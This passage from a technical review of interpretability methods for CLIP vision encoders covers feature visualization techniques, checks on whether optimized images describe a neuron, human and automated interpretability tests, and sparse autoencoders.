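Suppose that enlarging copies each coarse pixel into a block of $s\times s$ fine ones, where $s=224/r$. Then $U_r^{\top}$ adds up the gradient over each block. If all the pixels in a block should become brighter, the layer multiplies that change by $s^2$, which is 50,176 for the single-pixel layer ($r=1$), but if half should become brighter and half darker, the contributions cancel and the layer doesn't change. Only layers with more than about $2f$ pixels per side can represent a wave with $f$ cycles across the image. Adding up their factors gives roughly $224^2/(2f)$, or less near the finest detail, so coarse shapes grow much faster than fine ones.

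Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the method avoids noise, and this calculation explains it only partly. It suggests that the layers work similarly to the Fourier parametrization, which under plain gradient ascent favours coarse waves even more strongly, by a factor proportional to $1/f^2$. The short run may matter as much as the layers, because it gives fine patterns little time to catch up with coarse ones.

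| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Plain stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.2 |
| Steps | 100 |
| Augmented copies per step | 32 |
| Shift | Up to 56 pixels in each direction |
| Canvas | 336 × 336 pixels, cropped to the central 224 × 224 at the end |
| Added noise | Standard deviation 0.2 |
| Encoders | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and two OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 models trained on different data |

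The large canvas leaves a 56-pixel margin on every side, so a shifted view never runs off the edge or needs padding. Only about one in 1,400 whole-pixel shifts keeps a pattern aligned with the 32-pixel patches. The procedure averages the gradients of the three encoders, which helps because a pattern that relies on a peculiarity of one encoder often fails on the others. However, Fort and Whitaker call this gain marginal and say that a single encoder is enough. This matters for interpretation because an image made with three encoders can't be attributed to any one of them.

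The published ablation has three pictures. Optimizing the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding augmentations and the extra encoders gave some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the layers gave a natural-looking image. The ablation includes no measurements and omits some useful combinations, such as the layers without augmentations, or Fourier coefficients in place of the layers. According to the text, the shifts and the noise are both crucial. The layers clearly helped, but the ablation doesn't show whether the older Fourier parametrization would have done as well with the same augmentations and the same short run.

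Fort and Whitaker also report that the finished images have the frequency spectrum of photographs, with power falling roughly as $1/f^2$. The layers push the image toward this spectrum anyway, so this is weak evidence that the encoder has learned the statistics of natural images. Reconstruction is a better test of what it has learned. When the target was a photograph's embedding instead of a caption's, the method recovered the main parts of the scene, their arrangement and the colours from 512 numbers, though the fine details varied from run to run.

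Many of the showcase pictures depend on extra weighted prompts. A weight of −0.3 on "Optical Character Recognition" discourages written text, −0.3 on "multiple exposure" discourages overlapping pictures, and +0.3 on a string of computer-graphics terms makes the result look more polished. Without the first prompt, CLIP's gradient tends to produce an image with the caption written in it. This is expected from an encoder that recognizes words in pictures, and someone studying the encoder would want to see it, so the extra prompts are better left out for interpretation.

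The article says that models other than ViTs work similarly well, which is consistent with the RN50 inversions by Kazemi and colleagues. It doesn't name these models, but among CLIP encoders they are most likely ResNets or ConvNeXts. It also says that some CLIP models, again unnamed, were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason. If encoders of similar design differ this much, a failure on one ViT is poor evidence about ViTs in general.

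All of this concerns the final embedding, and Fort and Whitaker mention inner layers only as future work. Adapting the method to a feed-forward neuron would be a small technical change. One would keep the resolution layers, shifts and noise, and replace the cosine with the neuron's summed activation. The learning rate would need adjusting because plain gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of the objective, and activations, unlike cosines, vary in scale from neuron to neuron.

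### Adversarially trained encoders

One can also reduce noisy patterns by changing the encoder. Adversarial training teaches a network to respond to images with small, deliberately misleading alterations as it would to the originals. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that high-frequency patterns are less common in images optimized on such networks, which agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' results on a robust ResNet-50.

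None of the studies discussed here tried its method on an adversarially trained CLIP encoder, though it would be natural to expect the same of CLIP. A fair test would invert the same captions, with the same settings, on an encoder before and after adversarial training. Even a clear success would have limited use for understanding the original encoder, because the additional training may change what the neurons respond to.

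### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

For single neurons, Fel and colleagues proposed MACO (magnitude constrained optimization). Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. The 2017 Fourier recipe optimizes both and merely slows down the growth of high frequencies. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

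$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[a\big(t(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves into pixels, $t$ is a random augmentation and $a$ is the target activation. MACO fixes the magnitudes because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fel and colleagues had also found that Fourier images for the output neurons of a ViT contained much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, which they didn't see in older networks such as VGG. Slowing down the fine detail was evidently not enough for the ViT, whereas fixing the magnitudes rules out the excess altogether.

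The only remaining augmentations are uniform noise of up to 0.1 and random crops that average a quarter of the image. The optimization takes 256 steps.

Fixing the Fourier magnitudes also fixes the image's total contrast, because the sum of squared pixel values depends only on them. A small object on a plain background would have less contrast than this, so the optimization has to add detail to the rest of the frame. MACO therefore adds a transparency mask that hides areas where the gradient was weak throughout the optimization. Neurons that respond to regular stripes are harder to visualize, because a striped image's spectrum has a few sharp peaks that the average spectrum of many photographs lacks. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative image may sometimes need to depart from the natural spectrum.

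The MACO paper tests the method on three ImageNet classifiers but no CLIP encoder. The classifiers are a ResNet, a ViT and FlexiViT, a transformer that accepts several patch sizes. Six other classifiers assigned 48 to 84 percent of the ViT's MACO images to the intended class, compared with 25 to 62 percent of its Fourier images. The paper reports measurements only for output neurons and shows images without scores for channels inside the two transformers.

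In their ablation on FlexiViT, removing crops and noise raised the average score of the target class from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs by both of the measures they used. The Fourier recipe reached 3.2 with its own, longer list of augmentations and 12.4 without any. Most of the drop in score therefore came from the augmentations, and the fixed spectrum itself didn't seem to lower it much.

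### VITAL: matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes a new image so that its activations in several layers match the distribution of activations from real reference images, instead of maximizing the target's activation. For an output neuron, the references are 50 random photographs of its class. For an inner neuron, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

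The comparison ignores position. Suppose a channel has four positions with activations 3, 0, 1 and 2 in the current image, and the references, sorted and averaged, have 5, 1, 0 and 0. The method assigns the largest reference value to the position that is already strongest, the next largest to the second strongest, and so on. The targets for the four positions are then 5, 0, 0 and 1, and the loss is the mean squared difference:

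$$\frac{(3-5)^2+(0-0)^2+(1-0)^2+(2-1)^2}{4}=1.5$$

The object can appear anywhere, but the number of strongly active positions has to be similar to that in real images. Twenty copies of a motif would produce far too many strongly active positions, so VITAL penalizes the repetition that maximizing a summed activation encourages.

For inner neurons, the method multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. This serves the same purpose as the gradient factor in Goh's faceted feature visualization. The reference patches for a neuron that detects animals' ears may be full of grass, and without the relevance factor the method would reproduce the grass too.

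Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to evaluate visualizations of other models. They made images for the output neurons of several ImageNet classifiers and classified each image with a CLIP ViT-B/32. The table gives the percentage it assigned to the intended class.

| Classifier | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
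| ViT-L/32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

VITAL's images were about as recognizable as photographs. MACO did much worse here than in its own paper, although the networks, judges and image sizes all differ. The older methods did better on ViT-L/32 than on ResNet-50, so the difference between transformers and convolutional networks alone doesn't explain their failures.

The tests on inner neurons cover only 90 neurons in ResNet-50. Görgün and colleagues compared the optimized images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A VITAL image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these photographs about 56 percent of the time, a Fourier image 31 percent and a MACO image 26 percent. Oddly, the two methods designed to maximize activation did worse at it than VITAL, which is not designed to do so. Their settings may not have suited these neurons, since settings carry over poorly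 between networks. By the standard that Zimmermann and colleagues applied, however, many of those images would count as unfinished optimizations.

The researchers list applying VITAL to CLIP's ViT encoders as future work. For inner neurons, this would also require a measure of relevance that works with attention. The researchers also clustered the patches that activate a polysemantic ResNet-50 channel and made one image per cluster, which separated, for example, burritos from dogs' bodies. This approach would be valuable for CLIP because it could separate the facets of a multimodal neuron, if the image collection contains drawings and written words.

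### Diffusion models: EnergyDPS and DEXTER

A diffusion model is a generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture through many small steps of noise removal. Like any generator, it can make a picture more realistic but less faithful to the network under study. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a trade-off that one can write down. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ under the diffusion model and $s(x)$ the target's activation. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to $p$ (as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

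$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from approximately this distribution. At each step of noise removal, it predicts the finished image, computes the target's activation on that prediction, and moves the noisy image a little in the direction that raises it.

Suppose that 1 percent of the diffusion model's pictures contain a violin and activate the target at 10, while the rest don't activate it. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula multiplies the odds of a violin by $e^5\approx148$, so about 60 percent of the samples will contain one. If the model assigned zero probability to violins, no value of $\beta$ would produce one.

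Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without captions, and not on CLIP. They mainly targeted the features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For 100 random features, the images scored higher than MACO's on automatic measures of image quality at similar activations. GPT-5.4 also rated how clearly the images in sets of four shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rating was above 2.5 for 74 of 100 features but only 28 of 100 single neurons. If a neuron doesn't respond to a single clear subject, making its images more realistic can't give them one.

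For one feature, samples at lower activations had green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, while samples at high activations consistently showed a tennis ball in varied surroundings. Ordinary activation maximization looks for the highest activation, so it would probably have found only the ball.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimizes a text prompt instead of an image. A language model proposes words, Stable Diffusion generates an image from them, and the target's activation in an image classifier guides the choice of the next words. The paper tests the method on output neurons and some neurons in the layer before them, but not on any CLIP encoder. The prompt is readable, but the method can only find what a short prompt can describe. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on one DINOv3 feature, the best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other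 methods reached about 15. Using it on CLIP would be further complicated because Stable Diffusion interprets its prompts with CLIP's own text encoder. An association shared by CLIP's text and image encoders could enter the picture through the generator and be mistaken for a finding about the image encoder.

### Does the prior supply the picture?

These methods have improved the images partly by adding a prior, meaning knowledge of what images look like. A common worry is that a strong prior also supplies the content of the images. The methods differ greatly in how much prior knowledge they add.

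| Method | What it takes from real images | Targets tested in the paper | CLIP encoder tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inversion | Nothing directly | Caption vectors | Yes, legible on ViT-B/16 and RN50 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis | Nothing directly | Caption and image vectors | Yes, legible on ViT-B/32 |
| MACO | An average strength for each frequency | Output neurons and inner channels | No |
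| VITAL | Activations from 50 images chosen for the target | Output neurons; inner neurons in ResNet-50 | No |
| EnergyDPS | A generator trained on ImageNet | Transcoder features and neurons | No |
| DEXTER | Stable Diffusion and a language model | Output neurons and the layer before | No |

The worry hardly applies to the first three rows. Like Fourier coefficients, a sum of layers or an average spectrum contains no particular objects, although the caption in an inversion may name some. Such a prior can still leave things out; MACO's fixed spectrum, for example, may omit regular stripes.

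The worry is largely justified for VITAL. When Görgün and colleagues chose the reference images at random, without regard to the target, the generated images lost their coherence. When they mixed 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from other classes into the references for ResNet-50's output neurons, the share of generated images that CLIP assigned to the right class fell from 66.6 percent to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 percent. ResNet-50 still classified at least 99.8 percent of them correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem with the references. A VITAL image is best understood as a summary of dataset examples, filtered by their relevance to the neuron. Its resemblance to the neuron's top photographs is therefore not independent confirmation, unlike the match that Ghiasi and colleagues found for their image of skulls.

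Both the target feature and the prior influence the images EnergyDPS produces. Without guidance, samples activated one feature at about 0.001 on average. As guidance raised this average to 6, 10 and 16, the set of samples moved steadily further from the unguided ones. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained only on faces, one quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another hardly changed. These scores measure how good a picture looks, so they don't measure whether faces appeared for features unrelated to faces.

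In another experiment that bears more directly on the worry, they added a second objective, matching a CLIP prompt about a great white shark, and varied its weight. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the content of the images changed markedly. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally strongly. Here the prompt determined which of them was produced, and in ordinary use the generator would. High activation is necessary for a faithful image, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature determined the subject.

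This matters especially for CLIP because the most interesting neurons in its ResNet encoders respond to drawings, logos and written words, which are rare in ImageNet. A generator trained on ImageNet would tend to render such a neuron as a photograph and drop the other facets, yet the result would look more convincing than a distorted Fourier image with a few letters in it. The layers of Direct Ascent Synthesis are therefore a better choice than a diffusion model for a first attempt on a feed-forward neuron in a CLIP ViT, even if the images are less pretty.

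Changing one component at a time is the most direct way to find out where the content of an image came from. Keeping the prior and the random starting point while switching to an unrelated neuron shows what the prior produces regardless of the target. If both neurons yield a dog on a lawn, the dog is not informative about either neuron. Keeping the neuron and switching to a differently trained generator shows which parts of the image remain. Kazemi and colleagues in effect ran a third version by keeping the procedure and changing the encoder, so the procedure can't explain the large differences between OpenAI's model and the LAION models. Carnemolla and colleagues deliberately started their method with the wrong word, such as "lion" for the class tiger. It still produced features of the right class, which suggests that the classifier had more influence than the starting prompt.

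To help readers who have only the published pictures, a paper should report the neuron's activation on the finished image, on the best photographs and on the generator's unguided samples. It should show several images per neuron from different starting points, since a subject that appears in only one may be an accident. It should also disclose any hand-picked reference images or extra prompts, because whatever those contain can't count as a finding. Unexpected details that the prior was unlikely to supply deserve the most attention, such as the word "Imbewu" in the image for the South Africa neuron.

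## Checking whether an image describes the neuron

A legible optimized image shows what a neuron responds to most strongly. If fully optimized, it should activate the neuron at least as strongly as any of the about 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. Nearly all activations in ordinary use are far weaker, and some neurons respond to different things at that level. The East Africa neuron, for example, responds most strongly to flags but at medium strength mostly to people's appearance. The image may also show only one facet of what the neuron responds to. And because it is unlike anything in the encoder's training data, nothing in training ensured that the neuron's response to it would make sense. Someone can also deliberately make optimized images misleading, so images from unfamiliar weights deserve extra suspicion.

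The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious.

### Real images, activation and new starting points

The first step is to compare the image with dataset examples. This works best if one person describes the photographs and another describes the optimized image, because someone who has just seen a skull in the optimized image will easily find a theme of death in the photographs. If the two descriptions agree, that is good evidence that the neuron responds to the subject they share. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the photographs may share something that doesn't affect the neuron, or the optimized image may show only one facet of what the neuron responds to. For CLIP, the dataset should include drawings, logos and rendered words as well as photographs.

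The next step is to compare activations. For an optimized image $x^*$ and a collection $D$ of real images, compute

$$R=\frac{a(x^*)}{\max_{x\in D}a(x)}$$

on the finished image, without augmentations or added noise. An $R$ below 1 points to an unfinished optimization. If $R$ is far above 1, the image may simply repeat its motif, so it is worth also comparing the highest activation at any single position.

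Repeating the optimization from other starting points can reveal facets that the first run missed. If a fifth of all random starts lead to a second facet, ten runs still have an 11 percent chance of missing it. More runs won't reveal a facet that gradient ascent never reaches from noise, so the term that rewards differences between images is worth adding. Zimmermann and colleagues increased its weight tenfold at a time until the images no longer matched the activation of the strongest photograph, then used a binary search to look for the largest weight that still worked. This produces about as varied a set of images as the activation check allows.

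### Labelling images at every activation level

These checks give little information about a neuron's middle range of activation. A conditional probability plot covers the whole range by showing the share of images in each category at each activation level. Goh and colleagues published three such plots, for which Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images.

As with the Trump neuron, the images to be labelled come in equal numbers from each activation interval, because strong activations are so rare that a random sample of a thousand images might contain none.

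Besides the Trump and East Africa neurons, Goh and colleagues plotted what they call the mental illness neuron. It responds to words such as "depression" and "therapy" and to insults such as "psycho", and more weakly to drugs and to sad or stressed faces. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most could easily miss the faces. Its most negative values come from exercise, sports and music events.

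Like the 90 percent figure for the Trump neuron, the plots show precision (the share of strongly activating images that belong to a category) but not recall (the share of the category's images that activate the neuron strongly). Suppose a collection of one million images includes 1,000 violins, and 95 of the 100 strongest activations come from violins. The precision is 95 percent, but the recall is 9.5 percent. The other 905 violins are among the 999,900 weakly activating images, about one in 1,100. If the plot uses 50 images from that range, there is a 96 percent chance that none of them shows a violin, so the plot would probably not reveal the low recall.

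Measuring recall means choosing images by category and then looking at the neuron's activations on them, as Goh and colleagues did with web photographs of people at microphones. The result depends on where the images come from. A search engine tends to return typical, clear pictures, which probably makes recall look higher than it is.

The labelling was also only partly blind. The labeller didn't know the activations but knew the hypothesis about the neuron and chose the categories with it in mind. A second labeller who gets only the list of categories would be a useful control. Zhou and colleagues went further in their tests on another encoder: four people and two AI models each described sets of four generated images without knowing which method had made them. They reported agreement between the descriptions as part of the result and measured it with CLIP's text encoder. In a study of CLIP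 itself, a different text model would be safer.

### Can people predict a neuron's response?

If an image describes a neuron well, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the neuron responds to new photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on nine models. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a neuron strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strong one, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The screen also showed nine strongly activating reference images on one side and nine weakly activating ones on the other. Depending on the condition, the references were either all ImageNet photographs or all optimized images, nine that maximized the activation and nine that minimized it.

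The experiment covered 767 neurons (or other channels, such as those of normalization layers). For each model, the researchers drew 84 by randomly choosing a layer and then a channel within it. Each channel received 30 valid responses. A participant completed at least five practice trials, 40 real ones and five with an obvious answer to catch inattention. More than 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between models, so the experiment could easily miss smaller ones.

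With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. Optimized images, which were made for seven models but not for the two ViTs, helped less in all seven. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all models, but with optimized images this held for two models at most. A person's feeling that they understand an optimized image is therefore weak evidence that they can predict anything from it.

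The CLIP ResNet-50 did not stand out. It scored about 80 percent with photographs and considerably lower with optimized images, significantly below the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The paper shows scores for single models in charts without printed values, but readers can compute exact figures from the released data, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which includes the responses, the query photographs and the references.

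For this encoder and an ordinary ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder. They took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations and the weakly activating one from the 1st, instead of using the most extreme photographs. With optimized images as references, accuracy fell almost to chance. With photographs as references, it also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than 99 percent of ImageNet does, so the optimized images were of little use for predicting responses that are strong but not extreme.

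Zimmermann and colleagues consider the harder task fair because activations form a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top that might reflect different behaviour. They checked this on 15 neurons, all from GoogLeNet. But a neuron with a single peak can still respond to different things at different activation levels, as the East Africa neuron illustrates. Part of the drop may occur because the neuron responds to a different subject below its highest activations, which no maximally activating image could reveal.

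The results also may not apply to Goh's multimodal neurons. The tested neurons were drawn at random from layers at all depths, while Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer. All the query photographs came from ImageNet, so participants could gain little from noticing that a neuron also responds to a drawing or a written name.

It is not entirely clear which CLIP weights the experiment used. The paper describes both CLIP encoders as trained on 400 million LAION samples and cites OpenCLIP for them, but it also cites OpenAI's original paper for the ResNet-50. The retrained ResNet-50s listed in ITRA's manual used only 12 or 15 million pairs. So the ResNet was probably OpenAI's own, which was also trained on 400 million pairs, and the ViT an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION.

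With photographs as references, participants did better on deeper layers of both CLIP encoders. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its score was 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.64 for the CLIP ViT, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. This supports starting with a late layer in CLIP, though it isn't direct evidence about optimized images.

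### Automated scores and newer human tests

Human experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a query photograph $q$ and a set of references $E$, with $+$ for strong activation and $-$ for weak. The probability of a correct choice is

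$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how quickly differences in similarity lead to confident choices. Averaging $p$ over 20 trials gives the unit's score.

With photographs as references, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores across single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the noise in the human data. The score also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard. For optimized images, the only reported correlation is 0.95, between averages for whole models. A high score for one neuron's optimized image is therefore less trustworthy than a high score for its dataset examples.

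The researchers computed the score with photographs for 835 models. Among the nine from the human experiment, the CLIP ResNet-50 had the second-highest average, after GoogLeNet, and the CLIP ViT-B/32 had the lowest. The averages of all 835 models lie between about 0.80 and 0.91, so the gap between the two CLIP models is modest. The comparison also involves different kinds of layers, since the study included only linear layers for ViTs. DreamSim builds partly on networks trained like CLIP, which might favour CLIP models but would not explain the ViT's low score.

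*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses CLIP models to score how clearly a unit's example images share a theme. In user studies, scores from newer and better-performing CLIP models matched people's judgments more closely. By these measures, ViTs and smaller, weaker convolutional networks were usually harder to interpret.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the two-choice task itself. In one experiment, photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it, replaced the nine strongly activating references. Participants should have dropped to 50 percent, but they still scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a ViT-B/32. They could work by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, for example, the photograph without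 corn is probably the right answer. The ViT's original score was lower than the ResNet's (80 percent against 83), but it was further above its baseline. Nobody has published such a baseline for the CLIP ResNet-50, so it is unclear how much of its 80 percent reflects understanding.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph, and in the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons.

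| Encoder | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

SigLIP is another model trained on images and captions, while the two DINO models learned from images alone. Participants could locate CLIP's features well above chance, though less well than those of the ViT trained on labels. They were most confident with DINOv2 but did worst with it on both tasks. They always saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, so we can't tell how much the MACO image helped. All the encoders were ViTs, so the experiment doesn't allow a comparison with CLIP's ResNets.

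### A worked reading of the music neuron

The music neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues found in block 10 of a CLIP ViT is a good exercise because its optimized image, a disco ball, is easy to recognize but somewhat misleading. The first row of the table reports a published result, and the other rows are invented to show how to read such results.

| Check | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, a performer | The subject is broader than disco balls |
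| Activation | $R=0.75$; after 200 more steps without noise, $R=1.2$ and still a disco ball | The first image was unfinished, but its subject was right |
| New starting points | Seven disco balls, two loudspeakers, one illegible image | At least two facets |
| Blind labels, top of the range | 84% music equipment, performers or disco balls | High precision for music |
| Blind labels, middle of the range | 20% music, 56% coloured lights at night | The subject changes below the top |
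| Recall on 300 music pictures | 40% activate it strongly, including few violins or orchestras | Mostly amplified music |
| Two-choice test at the 99th percentile | 54% correct with disco balls, 71% with photographs, 52% with uninformative references | The disco ball alone predicts almost nothing |

On these results, a fair description would be "amplified music and the places where people dance to it, and, more weakly, coloured lights in the dark". The disco ball fits that description, but nobody could have worked out the rest from it. Finding out whether the neuron is multimodal would still require testing drawings of loudspeakers and rendered words such as "karaoke". If "karaoke" activated it strongly but "symphony" didn't, the written words would support the same narrower reading as the photographs.

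## Finding concepts in ViT CLIP encoders without optimized images

An illegible image from a ViT encoder can mean that the neuron doesn't represent a recognizable concept, or that gradient ascent failed to produce an image of the concept it represents. Some ViT neurons, such as the morbidity and music neurons, respond to a broad subject, but these examples don't show how common such neurons are. Other methods look for concepts without optimizing an image. One traces a neuron's contribution to CLIP's output and describes that contribution in words. Another replaces the neurons with a larger set of units that may be easier to interpret.

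### Tracing a neuron to the output

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies mainly OpenAI's ViT-B/32. It measures a feed-forward neuron's second-order effect, which is the neuron's contribution to the class token through later attention heads. Feed-forward layers also add to the class token directly, but in CLIP this direct contribution is nearly the same for every image. Switching a neuron off to see how the embedding changes also reveals little, because many neurons carry the same information and the others make up for the missing one.

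Let $h_p(x)$ be the neuron's activation at token $p$, which is either a patch or the class token, and let $w$ be the vector that one unit of activation adds to that token. When a later head $k$ updates the class token, it gives token $p$ the attention weight $\alpha_{k,p}(x)$ and multiplies what it takes by a fixed matrix $V_k$. A final linear map $P$ leads to the embedding. Leaving out normalization steps, the second-order effect is

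$$\phi(x)=\sum_k\Big(\sum_p \alpha_{k,p}(x)\,h_p(x)\Big)\,P V_k w$$

The sum in brackets is a single number that depends on the image, while the vector $PV_kw$ is the same for all images. A strong activation at a patch that no later head attends to adds nothing to this sum.

To find out where these effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over about 5,000 photographs, one layer at a time, and measured ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10 of the 12. In layer 9, it fell to 29.6 percent. Averaging the neurons' overall effects in that layer lowered it only to 52.3 percent, since the rest of the network could partly compensate for the change. Each neuron's effect was large for fewer than 2 percent of images, and averaging it for the others made little difference.

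For each neuron, they then found the direction in the embedding space along which its effect varied most. In layer 9 this direction accounted for only 48.2 percent of the variance, but keeping nothing else hardly changed the accuracy. Since captions have vectors in the same space, one can write the direction $r$ as a weighted sum of a few text vectors $t_j$:

$$r\approx\sum_j \gamma_j t_j,\qquad \text{with at most } m \text{ of the } \gamma_j \text{ different from zero}$$

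An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts. It picks the text vector that best matches $r$, fits its weight, subtracts the result, and looks for the best match to what remains, refitting all the weights each time. The candidates were either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. These are the texts with positive weights among the top four for three neurons in layer 9:

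| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | Falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather; a holiday service |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | A lime garnish; candies in glass containers; a melting popsicle |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | A stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a celebrity endorsing a brand; a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

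Neuron 4 looks much like the topic neurons in RN50x4, since snow and a holiday service both belong to winter but don't look alike. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that the neurons are polysemantic, and cite neuron 2914, whose strongest effects come from pictures of cars and boats. But yachts, limousines, pinstriped suits and celebrities might also belong to one broad subject, luxury, with the dog as the only clear exception.

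The length of the descriptions also makes polysemanticity hard to judge. Accuracy approached its original level with 128 texts per neuron, which is a lot for a vector of 512 numbers. Almost any direction that isn't close to a single caption will take many texts to describe, some of them unrelated, so a long list is weak evidence that the neuron has many meanings. The researchers don't report how many neurons are polysemantic.

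Their better evidence comes from a prediction about the whole model. They collected words that shared neurons with a class, had a language model write scenes around those words, and generated pictures of a different class in these scenes. Of 100 such pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer. The average was 0.3 with words from randomly chosen neurons and 3.3 with words chosen only for the similarity of their text vectors. For the other four pairs of classes, the number misclassified ranged from 5.3 to 8.0. These overlaps between concepts therefore affect CLIP's output, though usually not by much.

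In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) also object to inferring a neuron's role from its strongest activations, since even a negative activation can support a prediction. They train a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's embedding space, so that its output matches both the input image and the label the model predicts. Passing a single neuron through this map gives a vector that can be compared with the embeddings of words. They grade the resulting descriptions on the output neurons of classifiers, whose correct names are known. This doesn't show how accurate the method is for neurons deep inside CLIP.

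### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. From a layer's vector $v$ it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b$$

and training minimizes

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$$

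The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features $z_k$ at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest features. Training uses no labels, so researchers usually identify what a feature responds to by looking at the images that activate it most.

In an early experiment from 2024, an autoencoder with about 65,000 features was trained on the class token in a late layer of a large CLIP ViT, using roughly a million ImageNet photographs. About 26 features were active per image, and together they explained 86 percent of the variance. There were features for France, Harry Potter, the First World War and taxidermy, and one for repeated identical animals or people, which resembles the repetition neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues described. By contrast, the top images for a feed-forward neuron in the same model typically mixed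 three or four unrelated subjects. However, the vast majority of the autoencoder's features activated rarely, apparently at random, and pointed in almost the same direction, so they represented far fewer than 65,000 distinct concepts.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on every layer of ViT-B/32. They set one feature at a time to a high value in all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a list of 5,000 words. If the probability ends up spread evenly over $n$ words, the feature's steerability score is $1/n$. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

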